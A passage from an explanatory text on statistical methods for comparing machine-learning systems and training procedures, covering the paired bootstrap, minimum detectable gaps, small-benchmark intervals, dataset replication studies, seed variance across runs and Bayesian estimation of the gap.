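### The paired bootstrap

Koehn (2004) proposed using the bootstrap to compare translation programs by BLEU, a score based on how many phrases a translation shares with reference translations. Like the F-score, BLEU isn't an average over items, so the formula above doesn't apply. The bootstrap instead estimates the chance error by resampling the test set.

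Unlike the randomisation test, which keeps the items fixed and shuffles the system labels, the bootstrap keeps the labels and resamples the items. It uses the benchmark as a stand-in for the larger set of possible items it was drawn from.

1. Compute the gap on the 500 items.
2. Draw 500 items from the benchmark at random with replacement, so that some items appear twice or more and others not at all. Keep both systems' results with each item.
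3. Compute both systems' scores on this resample, and the gap between them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, say 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 gaps and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span a 95% confidence interval.

The bootstrap is paired because step 2 draws whole items. In the example, the interval is again about −0.4 to 6.4. For plain accuracy, the bootstrap only reproduces the formula's result, and Miller considers it unnecessary unless the score or the sampling of items is complicated.

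Computing a p-value takes one more step, because it requires the gaps that would occur if there were no real difference. B leads by 3 points in the data, so the resampled gaps centre on 3. Subtracting the observed gap from every resampled gap centres them on 0 instead, so that a resampled gap of 6 points counts as 3 and a resampled gap of 0 counts as −3. *Bootstrap Hypothesis Testing and Permutation Tests* contrasts this method with the incorrect one, which skips the subtraction. Counting the resamples with a gap of at least 3 points would give about one half for almost any data. In the example, slightly under 5% of resamples have a gap of 6 points or more and about as many have a gap of 0 or less, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.09. For a one-sided test, the p-value is the share of resamples in which the gap is more than twice the observed one.

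Bestgen recommends the interval over the p-value because it shows how large the difference might be. In a comparison of five programs that judge the sentiment of laptop reviews, BERT-SPC beat the older MemNet by almost 5 points. The difference was significant, but the interval ran from 1.3 points, which a user would hardly notice, to 8 points, which would matter. In the same study, MemNet was significantly better than a third program and a fourth program was not, even though the lower ends of those two intervals were almost identical.

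### Is there a gap that is always large enough?

Researchers often use rules of thumb, such as treating a gain of half a BLEU point as a real improvement. Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*, checked such rules by running the paired bootstrap on every pair of systems entered in several public contests. In one contest, with 58 summarisation systems and 48 sets of documents, 47 pairs had a p-value between 0.04 and 0.06, and 95% of those had a gap below 1.10 ROUGE points. A reader who sees a gain of 1.10 points on the same test set can therefore guess that it is statistically significant.

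Pairs of systems from the same research group tended to reach significance at smaller gaps than pairs from different groups. A reading group at ÚFAL, a computational linguistics institute in Prague, collected the thresholds for other tasks:

| Task and score | Test set | Similar systems | Unrelated systems |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Grammatical links between words, accuracy | 690 Chinese sentences | 1.20 | 1.51 |
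| Translation, BLEU | 2,034 German sentences | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Matching words across languages, error rate | 100 sentences | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| Full sentence structure, F-score | One section of newspaper text | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The last two columns differ because of the covariance term. Similar systems make many of the same mistakes, so they have fewer discordant items and a smaller standard error.

In a blog post, *p-values, CDF's, NLP etc*, the computational linguist Brendan O'Connor objected that the study had rediscovered textbook statistics. A gap is significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and the standard error depends on the number of items and the spread of the paired differences. O'Connor argued that the formula alone makes clear that no single gap implies significance for a task. Berg-Kirkpatrick replied in the comments that every pair of systems has its own spread, so the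 formula doesn't guarantee that different pairs will have similar thresholds. In the data, near a p-value of 0.05, the size of the test set mattered much more than which systems were compared.

The formula shows what the threshold depends on, and only data can show how much the spread varies among real systems. But a rule of thumb applies only to one test set and the kinds of systems already tried on it. In the 500-item example, the smallest significant gap would be about 1.5 points for the most similar pair of systems and 6.6 for the least similar.

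### How many items a comparison needs

The same standard error shows in advance whether a benchmark is large enough. Suppose the true gap is δ. The estimated gap varies around δ with standard error SE, and the test calls it significant if it exceeds 1.96 SE. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the threshold must lie 0.84 SE below δ, because a normal distribution has 80% of its values above that point. So δ must equal 1.96 SE + 0.84 SE, or 2.80 SE. This is the minimum detectable gap:

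δ = 2.80 × √(Var(*D*) / *n*)

Solving for *n* gives the number of items required:

*n* = 7.85 × Var(*D*) / δ²

Other choices of threshold and power change only the constant. In the example, Var(*D*) is 0.1491, so detecting a true gap of 3 points takes 7.85 × 0.1491/0.0009, or about 1,300 items. An unpaired comparison would need about 3,550. With 500 items, the smallest detectable gap is about 4.8 points with pairing and 8.0 without.

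If B really is 3 points better, a benchmark of 500 items has about a 41% chance of showing a significant difference. The inconclusive result in the example is therefore weak evidence that the systems are equal. A significant result would have overstated the 3-point gap, because the estimated gap has to be at least 3.4 points to pass the threshold.

Because the formula squares the gap, small gaps take many more items to detect. With the same 15% of discordant items, detecting a true gap of 1 point takes nearly 12,000 items. Similar systems need fewer items than dissimilar ones. If two systems score 70.0% and 73.0%, detecting the 3-point gap takes about 250 items when the systems are as similar as those scores allow, and about 5,000 when they are as different as those scores allow.

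Miller recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example that requires 969. The example assumes that both systems' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, and it gives the variance of the paired difference as 1/9. Under those assumptions the variance is actually 1/12, which would require only 727 questions. The recommended minimum is still not excessive when answers are marked right or wrong, because those marks vary more than continuous scores.

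Many current benchmarks are far smaller. Agents' Last Exam, for example, has 122 tasks. Even if two systems disagreed on only 15% of them, the minimum detectable gap would be nearly 10 points, about four times Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Claude Opus 5.5.

### When the benchmark is small

The interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent draws is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that expert-written benchmarks often have only tens or hundreds of items, so error bars based on this approximation can be too narrow.

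The formula fails most clearly when a system gets every item right or every item wrong. If it gets 20 out of 20 right, the estimated variance is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The bootstrap gives the same interval, because every resample of 20 correct answers is also perfect. Bowyer and colleagues found such zero-width error bars in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics contest.

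They also measured how often the intervals contain the true value. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, and for each one they simulated 200 benchmarks each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. At 100 items, the nominal 95% interval for one system's accuracy contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap interval also fell short of 95%.

For a single accuracy, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval. The usual formula calculates the standard error from the observed accuracy. The Wilson interval instead calculates a standard error for each possible true accuracy *p*, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and includes every *p* within 1.96 of those standard errors of the observed accuracy. For 20 right answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. The Bayesian interval, which assumes beforehand that all accuracies are equally likely, gives almost the same range.

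For a paired comparison, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation. It draws 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation, weights each by how probable it makes the four counts in a table like the one for A and B, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted gaps as the interval. In their simulations of small benchmarks, this interval contained the true gap about as often as it should, while the normal and bootstrap intervals contained it too rarely.

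Two features of the simulation favour the Bayesian method. First, the simulation drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the method assumes, although the method generally did no worse than the normal interval when the authors changed that distribution. Second, it drew the two systems' accuracies independently, so they differed by 33 points on average. When the authors gave both systems the same accuracy, the normal and Bayesian intervals performed about equally well. People usually want a test for systems with similar accuracies, and for those systems the normal approximation does better than the main result suggests.

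Arawjo later tested more methods on benchmarks of up to 100 items, using both invented scores and random subsets of real results. For paired right or wrong marks, none of the bootstrap intervals reached its stated coverage, even at 100 items. Arawjo recommends an adjustment by Bonett and Price, which beat the Bayesian method in its worst cases and always covered the true gap at least 90% of the time. The adjustment adds one imaginary item that only A gets right and one that only B gets right, then applies the usual formula. If two systems agree on all 30 items of a benchmark, the unadjusted interval for the gap contains only zero, while the adjusted one runs from about −8.7 to 8.7 points. With the 500 items of the example, the adjusted interval is still −0.4 to 6.4 points.

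Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation is usually adequate for large benchmarks. They do not say how many items are enough, because that depends on the data. They argue that the alternatives are as easy to use and perform no worse on large benchmarks.

### Nobody drew the items at random

All these formulas assume that the items are a random sample, but benchmark items almost never are. People write them, copy them from examinations or collect them from websites, then discard the ones that seem ambiguous or too easy. There is no list of all possible coding problems from which to draw 500. Miller openly treats the super-population as hypothetical, and a critic can fairly object that the confidence interval describes random sampling that never took place.

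Researchers can partly test whether the assumption does any harm by gathering new items and checking whether the gaps persist. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues began with a case in which the assumption was true. They treated the 24,000 sentences of the Brown corpus, a collection of varied American writing, as the whole population and repeatedly drew test sets of 1,600 sentences from it. They used these to compare pairs of parsers, programs that identify the grammatical structure of a sentence. In 942 comparisons the p-value was between 0.04 and 0.06, and in 92% of these the parser that won on the test set was also better on the whole corpus.

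They then compared the parsers on one section of the *Wall Street Journal* and checked whether the winners also won on other text. For the 58 pairs with a p-value near 0.05, the same parser won 83% of the time on a second section of the newspaper, 71% on a third, and 48% on the Brown corpus, which is no better than chance. For pairs with p-values between 0.00125 and 0.0025, the figures were 97%, 95% and 73%. The newspaper results were thus a poor guide to other kinds of English unless the p-value was very low.

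In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to gather new items of the same kind as those in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These are collections of labelled photographs on which researchers had compared image classifiers for about a decade. They took new images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

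Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% (95% interval 82.5% to 83.2%) to 72.2%. Sampling error on 10,000 images is only about 1 point, too small to explain the drop. The interval covers only the variation from drawing different images from the same population, and the new set, though carefully reconstructed, turned out to come from a different population.

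The researchers traced much of the sensitivity to the step in which paid workers looked at candidate images and selected those that showed, for example, a particular breed of dog. They built three versions of the new ImageNet set that differed in how many of the workers had to select an image for it to be included. All three contained correctly labelled images, yet average accuracy was 14 points lower on the hardest version than on the easiest.

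The gaps between models carried over to the new test sets much better than the scores did. The order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line fitted the relation between old and new accuracy well, with a slope of 1.11 on ImageNet and 1.69 on CIFAR-10. A 3-point gap on the old images therefore corresponded on average to gaps of about 3.3 and 5.1 points on the new ones. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also describes MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for which researchers made a new test set from original digits that had gone almost unused. Later models kept their lead on the new items, so there is little sign that they had merely adapted to the old ones.

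Small gaps were less reliable. Among the top ImageNet models, the one originally ranked first came third on the new images, and the one ranked fourth came first. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) lists old and new ImageNet accuracies for another set of models. Among 43 of them, with old accuracies from 63.1% to 77.2%, 16 of the 42 pairs of neighbours in the ranking changed places. No two of these models changed places if their old accuracies were more than 1.4 points apart. If two models disagree on a fifth of 10,000 images, the 95% interval for their gap is about 0.9 points either side, so many of these reversals are no larger than expected under the sampling approach.

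Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores can fall while the order stays the same. Suppose each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill *s*, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then

accuracy = Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises steadily from 0 to 1. Harder images mean a larger μ and a lower accuracy for everyone, but the classifier with more skill is ahead on any test set. The authors present this as an illustration and not as the true explanation.

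The model assumes a single kind of difficulty, so no image can suit one classifier better than another. When that assumption fails, a ranking may not carry over. For example, a parser may handle financial news well and dialogue badly, and the order can then change with the mix of sentences. The two studies also compared different sorts of systems. The image classifiers ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy on the old ImageNet images, while the 58 pairs of parsers were selected because their gaps were only just large enough to be significant. A narrow lead like B's is more like the gaps between those parsers than the full range of image classifiers.

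## Comparing training procedures over repeated runs

Researchers who propose a training method often support it by comparing one model trained with the new method to one trained with the old. Even if both models answer thousands of benchmark items, the comparison has a sample of only one training run per method.

Suppose A and B come from two training procedures, and each procedure's scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points when only the seed changes. The variances of the two scores add, so the gap between one run of each has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.2, or 1.7 points, from run variation alone. Two identical procedures would then differ by 3 points or more about 8% of the time. Averaging five runs of each reduces the gap's standard deviation to 1.2 × √(2/5), or 0.76 points, so a 3-point gap between the averages would be almost four standard deviations from zero.

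### How much one run can mislead

Around 2010, machine translation systems used a weighted combination of several component scores. A program tuned the weights from random starting points, so tuning the same system twice produced two somewhat different translators. In *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation*, Clark, Dyer and colleagues (2011) tuned two Chinese-English systems 300 times each and two German-English systems 50 times each. The newer system in each pair scored higher on average, by 1.5 BLEU points for Chinese (49.9 against 48.4) and by 0.2 for German.

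Most researchers at the time tuned each system once. The p-value they got depended heavily on which runs they happened to draw:

| Runs drawn | Chinese-English p-value | German-English p-value |
|---|---:|---:|
| High-scoring older system, low-scoring newer one | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Median run of each | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Low-scoring older system, high-scoring newer one | 0.0003 | 0.003 |

Clark and his co-authors therefore extended the randomisation test to several runs. For each sentence, the test pools the translations from all runs of both systems, reassigns them at random to the two systems and recomputes the gap. Translations never move from one sentence to another, so differences in difficulty still cancel. In 250 simulated experiments with five runs of each system, 95% of the p-values lay between 0.001 and 0.034 for Chinese and between 0.001 and 0.38 for German. Even with 50 runs, some German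 p-values were as high as 0.33. They recommend at least three runs, and more for subtle improvements, but three would be too few for the German systems.

If a lucky run translates most sentences slightly better, shuffling sentence by sentence spreads that advantage over both systems and so understates how much whole runs vary. Swapping whole runs keeps the advantage together, but it leaves few possible arrangements. Three runs of each system can be divided in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1. With four runs of each, the minimum is 0.03, and with five it is 0.008.

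### A procedure tested against itself

Bad luck could hide a real improvement in the translation experiments, but luck can also produce an apparent improvement where none exists. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, measured how often this happens by comparing a training procedure with itself.

They chose seven tasks in which a program labels words in a text, for example by marking names of people and places. For each task, they trained the same neural network 100,000 times with different seeds. They then called half the networks method A and the other half method Ã, and used the paired bootstrap to compare pairs of networks, one from each half. Because the two methods were identical, a sound test of methods should find a significant difference in about 5% of comparisons.

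With one run of each, the test found one in 10.7% to 34.5% of comparisons, depending on the task. Four of the seven tasks show the pattern:

| Task | Gap that is just significant | Gap that 5% of pairs exceed | Significant, one run each | Significant, best of 50 | Significant, averages of 25 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Events in news (ACE 2005) | 1.97 | 4.32 | 34.5% | 29.1% | 4.7% |
| Names in English news | 0.42 | 0.83 | 31.0% | 21.7% | 5.2% |
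| Phrase boundaries | 0.20 | 0.30 | 18.4% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| Events (TempEval 3) | 1.19 | 1.48 | 10.7% | 9.4% | 4.7% |

The gaps, measured in F-score points, explain most of the variation in the false-positive rate. On the ACE events task, 5% of pairs differ by more than 4.32 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points for the gap between two runs. If the gaps follow a normal curve, about 37% would exceed the 1.97 points needed for significance, close to the 34.5% observed. Reimers and Gurevych do not blame the bootstrap, which tests whether two particular networks would do equally well on all such text. The mistake is to treat a result about those networks as a result about the methods used to train them.

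Careful researchers try to avoid submitting an unlucky run by training many models, scoring them on development data (examples kept aside for making choices) and submitting the best. Reimers and Gurevych tested this procedure too, picking the best of 50 networks on each side, and still found significant differences in 9.4% to 29.1% of comparisons.

Selection fails because a development score is a noisy measurement. Two networks with true accuracies of 80% and 76% might both score 78% on the development data by chance, so the researcher cannot tell which to submit. In the experiments, the rank correlation between development and test scores ranged from about zero to 0.42. Choosing from more runs helped only up to a point. For English names, the share of significant differences levelled off after 40 or 50 runs and was still 21% with 100. The paper recommends development sets about as large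 as the test set, which researchers often resist because it leaves less data for training.

Comparing averages solved the problem. Reimers and Gurevych compared 25 runs with 25 others using Welch's t-test, which measures the gap between two averages against the spread of the runs, and found significant differences in 4.6% to 5.2% of comparisons.

### More items can make the error worse

Twenty years earlier, Dietterich had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. He compared a decision tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new example the label of the most similar training example. He weakened whichever was better until the two had equal average accuracy, then tested them on many small samples of data. McNemar's test, applied to a single run of each, never exceeded its nominal false-positive rate in his experiments.

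The size of the test set can reconcile the two findings. Suppose 15% of items are discordant, as in the example, and models from one procedure differ in true accuracy with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. (Whether seeds produce real differences of that kind is disputed.) If the two procedures are equally good, a 5% test on one run of each gives these results:

| Items | Standard error the test uses | Standard deviation from runs | False-positive rate for procedures |
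|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 3.9 points | 1.7 points | 7% |
| 500 | 1.7 points | 1.7 points | 16% |
| 5,000 | 0.5 points | 1.7 points | 55% |

With 100 items, item noise is so large that variation between runs adds little. With 5,000 items, the test can detect small differences between the two models, including those caused by their seeds. Collecting more items therefore improves a comparison of two models, but it also makes it easier to mistake the effect of a seed for the effect of a training procedure.

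### Reusing a small data set

Dietterich considered researchers who had too little data to set aside several separate training sets and so had to divide one small sample repeatedly. He tested five ways of judging the results.

| Test | Training runs per procedure | False positives |
|---|---:|---|
| Difference of two proportions | 1 | Too many in some simulations |
| McNemar's test | 1 | Acceptable |
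| t-test on repeated random splits | Often 30 | Far too many |
| t-test on 10-fold cross-validation | 10 | Up to about twice the target |
| 5×2 cross-validation | 10 | Acceptable |

The test of two proportions ignores the pairing of the items. The t-test on random splits was the most popular test in the field at the time. A researcher repeatedly divides the data at random into a training part and a test part, trains both procedures and records the gap in their scores. The t-test then treats the gaps as independent, although every split draws on the same examples. If the sample contains many examples that suit procedure A, nearly every split will favour A. Dietterich found that adding more splits produced more false positives.

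Cross-validation divides the data into equal parts and uses each part once as the test set, training on the others. The test sets don't overlap, but with ten parts, any two training sets share most of their examples.

The cost of such overlap follows from the variance of an average. If *k* results each have variance σ² and every pair of them has correlation ρ, then

Var(average) = σ²/*k* + ((*k* − 1)/*k*) × ρσ²

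As the number of repetitions increases, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second grows towards ρσ². An ordinary t-test assumes that ρ is zero, so its standard error keeps falling even after more repetitions have stopped making the average more precise.

*Inference for the Generalization Error* (Nadeau and Bengio) uses this formula to correct the t-test on random splits. It approximates ρ by the fraction of the data used for testing. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the gaps multiplied by √(1/*k* + test size/training size) instead of the ordinary √(1/*k*). With 30 splits, each using two thirds of the data for training and one third for testing, the corrected standard error is four times as large.

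Dietterich's own proposal, 5×2 cross-validation, cuts the data in half, trains both procedures on each half and tests them on the other. This gives two gaps, and repeating it five times gives ten. The test statistic is

*t* = *d*₁ / √((*s*₁² + … + *s*₅²)/5)

where *d*₁ is the first gap and each *s*² is the variance estimated from the two gaps in one repetition. The result is significant at the 5% level if *t* is above 2.57 or below −2.57. Dietterich used a single gap in the numerator because the average of several was sometimes badly off. The choice has a price, since listing the same ten gaps in a different order can change the verdict. Alpaydin (1999), in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test*, noticed that the result could depend on things that should not matter, and proposed a version that combines several such statistics and has both fewer false positives and more power. Nadeau and Bengio also found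 the original test weak compared with their own.

Dietterich recommended 5×2 cross-validation for procedures that can be run ten times, partly because it measures the effect of changing the training set. Where only one run is possible, he recommended McNemar's test, the only single-run test with an acceptable false-positive rate, but warned against using it unless the researcher believes that variation from training is small. None of the tests was very powerful, and on a letter-recognition task, those with acceptable false-positive rates detected a difference of about 10 points only a third of the time.

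Recent results for repeated splitting are better than this history suggests. Under Nadeau and Bengio's approximation, if 20% of the data is kept for testing, no number of splits can improve precision more than having five times as much test data would. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) measured the benefit on tissue images and language tasks and found that 20 splits could be equivalent to about 11 times the test data. The results of different splits must therefore have been less correlated than the approximation implies. Eve and colleagues measured the precision of one procedure's score, and they expect comparisons between procedures to benefit as well.

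### Which parts of training to vary

Besides a seed and a data set, a modern training run needs hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model's weights). Usually a program tries many combinations and keeps the one with the best development score, and a different search can end with different settings.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured sources of variation in scores separately on five tasks, including image classification, sentiment analysis and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. For each source within training, they ran 200 seeds and held everything else fixed. Resampling the data caused the most variance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and the order of the training examples had about the same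 effect as the initial weights. The researchers also ran 20 independent hyperparameter searches with each of three search methods, and found that the choice of settings mattered about as much as the initial weights. The total variation was about as large as the typical improvement from one published record to the next.

The variation from separate sources of randomness doesn't simply add up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports results for language models with 300 million parameters, using five models per condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when both did. Independent effects would have combined to about 0.0105. A researcher who varies only one source therefore sees most of the variation that both produce, though five models give only a rough estimate of a standard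 deviation.

Hyperparameters are harder to handle because searching for them takes so much compute. Researchers usually search once and reuse the settings in every run. If the search happens to find settings that suit the procedure unusually well, every run benefits, and averaging the runs cannot remove the advantage. Bouthillier and his co-authors describe this with the same formula for correlated results. In the running example, a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same procedure would raise the standard deviation of a five-run gap from 0.76 to 1.1 points, and adding more runs could not bring it below 0.93.

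The formula also explains the counterintuitive advice to vary more things between runs to get a steadier average. Anything held fixed shifts all the scores in the same direction, whereas the effects of things that vary tend to cancel out.

Bouthillier and colleagues compared full repetition, in which every run has its own hyperparameter search, with doing a single search and reusing its result in every run. A hundred full repetitions took 1,070 hours, while a hundred runs after a single search took 21, about 51 times less. When those runs varied only the initial weights, which was then considered good practice, a hundred of them gave an estimate no more precise than two full repetitions would. When they varied everything except the hyperparameters, the estimate was as precise as one from between 2 and 100 full repetitions, depending on the task. Varying everything was never worse than varying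 only the weights, and it took no more computing time.

### How often the new method wins

A difference in averages is hard to judge without knowing how much the scores vary. Bouthillier and his co-authors suggest asking instead how often one procedure beats the other. They estimate this probability of outperforming by pairing up runs and counting wins:

P(B > A) = (pairs in which B scores higher) / (all pairs)

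They then resample the pairs to get a confidence interval. They declare B better only if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, and the upper end is above 0.75, which means the improvement might be large enough to matter. They chose 0.75 because it separated noise from typical published improvements on all five tasks.

If B's procedure really were 3 points better in the example, it would win 96% of pairs. If it were 1.1 points better, it would win 75%.

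They tested the criterion by simulating two procedures whose true difference they controlled:

| Rule | False positives | Real improvements missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| One run of each | About 10% | About 75% |
| Average of 50 runs, with a fixed minimum gap | Under 5% | About 90% |
| Probability of outperforming, 50 runs | About 5% | About 30% |

Averages did poorly because of the minimum gap, which was set at about two standard deviations of a single run to match typical published improvements. A procedure with an advantage that large would win 92% of pairs, so the rule was bound to reject one that wins 80%. A t-test's threshold depends on the number of runs and their spread, so it would not have this problem. The simulation is good evidence against judging averages by a rule of thumb, but it doesn't show that counting wins is better than an ordinary t-test.

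The criterion is also more lenient than requiring a 75% win rate, since only the upper end of the interval has to exceed 0.75. With 29 pairs, 20 wins (69%) are enough.

Counting wins and comparing averages can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose one procedure always scores 75%, while another scores 76% in two runs out of three and 69% in the third. The second wins two thirds of the comparisons, but its average is only 73.7%. Someone who can do only one run would probably prefer the first procedure, while someone who can train several models and discard the failures might reasonably choose the second.

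### How many runs are enough

Recommendations range from three to 29 runs because they assume different tests and different sizes of improvement. Reimers and Gurevych recommend at least six because, with five matched pairs, a test that uses only the signs and ranks of the differences cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold. Even if one procedure wins all five, the two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625. If it wins six out of six, the p-value is 0.03. Bouthillier and his co-authors recommend 29 runs to have a 95% chance of detecting a procedure that wins 75% of the time. The same formula gives about 180 runs for a procedure that wins 60% of the time and about 720 for one that wins 55%.

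For averages, the number follows from the formula for the number of items, with run variance in place of item variance. To detect a true gap δ with 80% power at the 5% level, each procedure needs about

*n* = 7.85 × 2σ² / δ²

runs. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points, that means 3 runs for a gap of 3 points, 6 for 2 points and 23 for 1 point. The smallest of these numbers should be somewhat larger in practice, because the researcher also has to estimate the standard deviation from the same few runs.

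A single run can give a very poor estimate of how well a training procedure performs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and spent weeks comparing training corpora using single runs. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 questions. The low-scoring model failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

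The three scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but the 95% interval for that figure runs from 2.3 to 27.7. Assuming 4.4 is correct, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 runs per recipe to detect their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. Both were beyond their budget. They could still support one comparison, a difference of 6.9 points between two kinds of recipe, which they had measured over 15 separately trained models.

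### What five runs on the same items leave out

Five runs of each procedure on the same 500 items show how much the scores depend on the seed, but not whether the lead would hold on other items. If the benchmark happens to have unusually many items that suit B's procedure, all five B models benefit. Further runs would make the average scores more precise but wouldn't remove that advantage. An error bar based on the standard deviation of 0.76 points would therefore be too short for a claim about new items.

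*VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, reports results from evaluating one model three times with different seeds. The standard deviation of its scores was below half a point on all five tasks checked. The developers warn readers not to use those figures to judge whether two models differ, because the items were the same each time. The model was not retrained between evaluations, but the warning applies equally to training runs that share a test set.

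Changing the seed also leaves the training data unchanged, but in experiments by Bouthillier and his co-authors, resampling the data affected results more than changing the initial weights did. An error bar is hard to interpret unless its author says what varied between runs, and at least one conference now asks for this information in its checklist.

### Models that are trained only once

Nobody will train a frontier model five times to find out how much its score depends on the seed, and customers for the finished model don't need to know. Bouthillier and his co-authors acknowledge that their methods don't apply to models bought through an API or entered in a competition, where only the test data can still vary.

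This is enough for a customer but not for a researcher. If a developer attributes a new model's 2-point lead to a better mixture of training data, a single run cannot separate the effect of the mixture from luck, however expensive a second run would be. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, similarly accepts a single seed for some quantities averaged over many prompts, but not for a 2-point gain in accuracy from training.

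Developers can repeat the experiment at a smaller scale, or use a substitute that takes less compute. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much the score varies across the last few checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). This needs only one run and captures the variation at the end of it, but would miss a difference that had affected the run from the start.

Researchers still seldom repeat training runs for large language models. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) calls repeated runs uncommon at its scale and cites two rival comparisons, on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, that ran each method once. It uses three seeds for nearly all its own models, which have up to 3.1 billion parameters. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) answers "No" to the checklist question about error bars, explaining that repeating full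 training runs would cost too much.

A common compromise is to repeat only the most important comparison. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether training a model briefly on artificial symbol sequences helps it learn language later. Most of its results come from single runs, but it uses three seeds for the key 3-billion-parameter models. The average gains for the three seeds were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so the seed hardly mattered. On a test of grammar, however, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have shown either a loss or a gain.

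How much scores vary between runs also depends on the benchmark. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight runs of models with 1.3 billion parameters. Scores on many benchmarks varied greatly, even with the data in the same order, while HellaSwag scores were relatively stable. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found a standard deviation of more than 4 points (a variance of 18) over five seeds on one small test of logical inference.

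Five runs can be enough when the difference is large compared with the spread. *SD-Search* (2026) reports five training runs for each of two methods of answering questions with a search engine. The new method averaged 42.8% and the older one 40.4%, each with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the new method scored higher on every seed. The paper calls the result consistent but does not present it as a formal test. A t-test on these figures would give a p-value below 0.002, whereas a test that counted only the five wins could not give one below 0.0625.

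## Estimating the size of the gap with a Bayesian model

The usual significance tests assume, as their null hypothesis, that two systems, or two training procedures, are equally good. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues argue in *Time for a Change* (2016) that no two classifiers have exactly the same accuracy, so the null hypothesis is always false and a researcher with enough data can always reject it. They think researchers want to know how probable it is that one system is better, and by how much, and should calculate those probabilities and abandon significance tests. Williams argues for the same approach in *Use Bayesian Paired Tests with a ROPE* (2026).

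### What a p-value leaves out

Benavoli and his co-authors compared classifiers on 54 public data sets, running 10-fold cross-validation ten times on each to get 100 gaps per data set. Many of their examples compare naive Bayes, a simple classifier, with a refinement of it called AODE. On one data set, the p-value was 0.077 with 15 of the gaps and 0.048 with all 100. The extra data made the result significant, although the difference between the classifiers was almost certainly less than 1 point.

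Two other data sets had nearly the same p-values, 0.62 and 0.60, but the gaps clustered near zero on one and spread much more widely on the other. The clustering suggests that the classifiers perform alike on the first data set. A reader couldn't tell the two cases apart from the p-values alone.

Benavoli and colleagues also object that a p-value depends on the researcher's intentions. Suppose one researcher planned to test exactly 500 items and another planned to stop once B was 15 items ahead, which happened after 500 items. They have the same data but should report different p-values. A Bayesian analysis would give both the same answer.

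### Prior and posterior

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each value of an unknown quantity is before anyone sees the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each value by the probability of the data if that value were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The result is the posterior:

P(value | data) ∝ P(data | value) × P(value)

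In the running example, the unknowns are four probabilities for a new item: that both systems get it right, that only A does (θ_A), that only B does (θ_B), and that neither does. The true gap is θ_B − θ_A. A common prior, the uniform Dirichlet distribution, treats every combination of four probabilities that add up to 1 as equally plausible. In effect, it adds one imaginary item to each cell of the table, so the counts of 320, 30, 45 and 105 become 321, 31, 46 and 106. The posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with these four numbers as parameters. A computer can draw thousands of combinations from it and calculate the gap in each.

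| True gap | Posterior probability |
|---|---:|
| B better by more than 1 point | 0.87 |
| Within 1 point either way | 0.12 |
| A better by more than 1 point | 0.01 |

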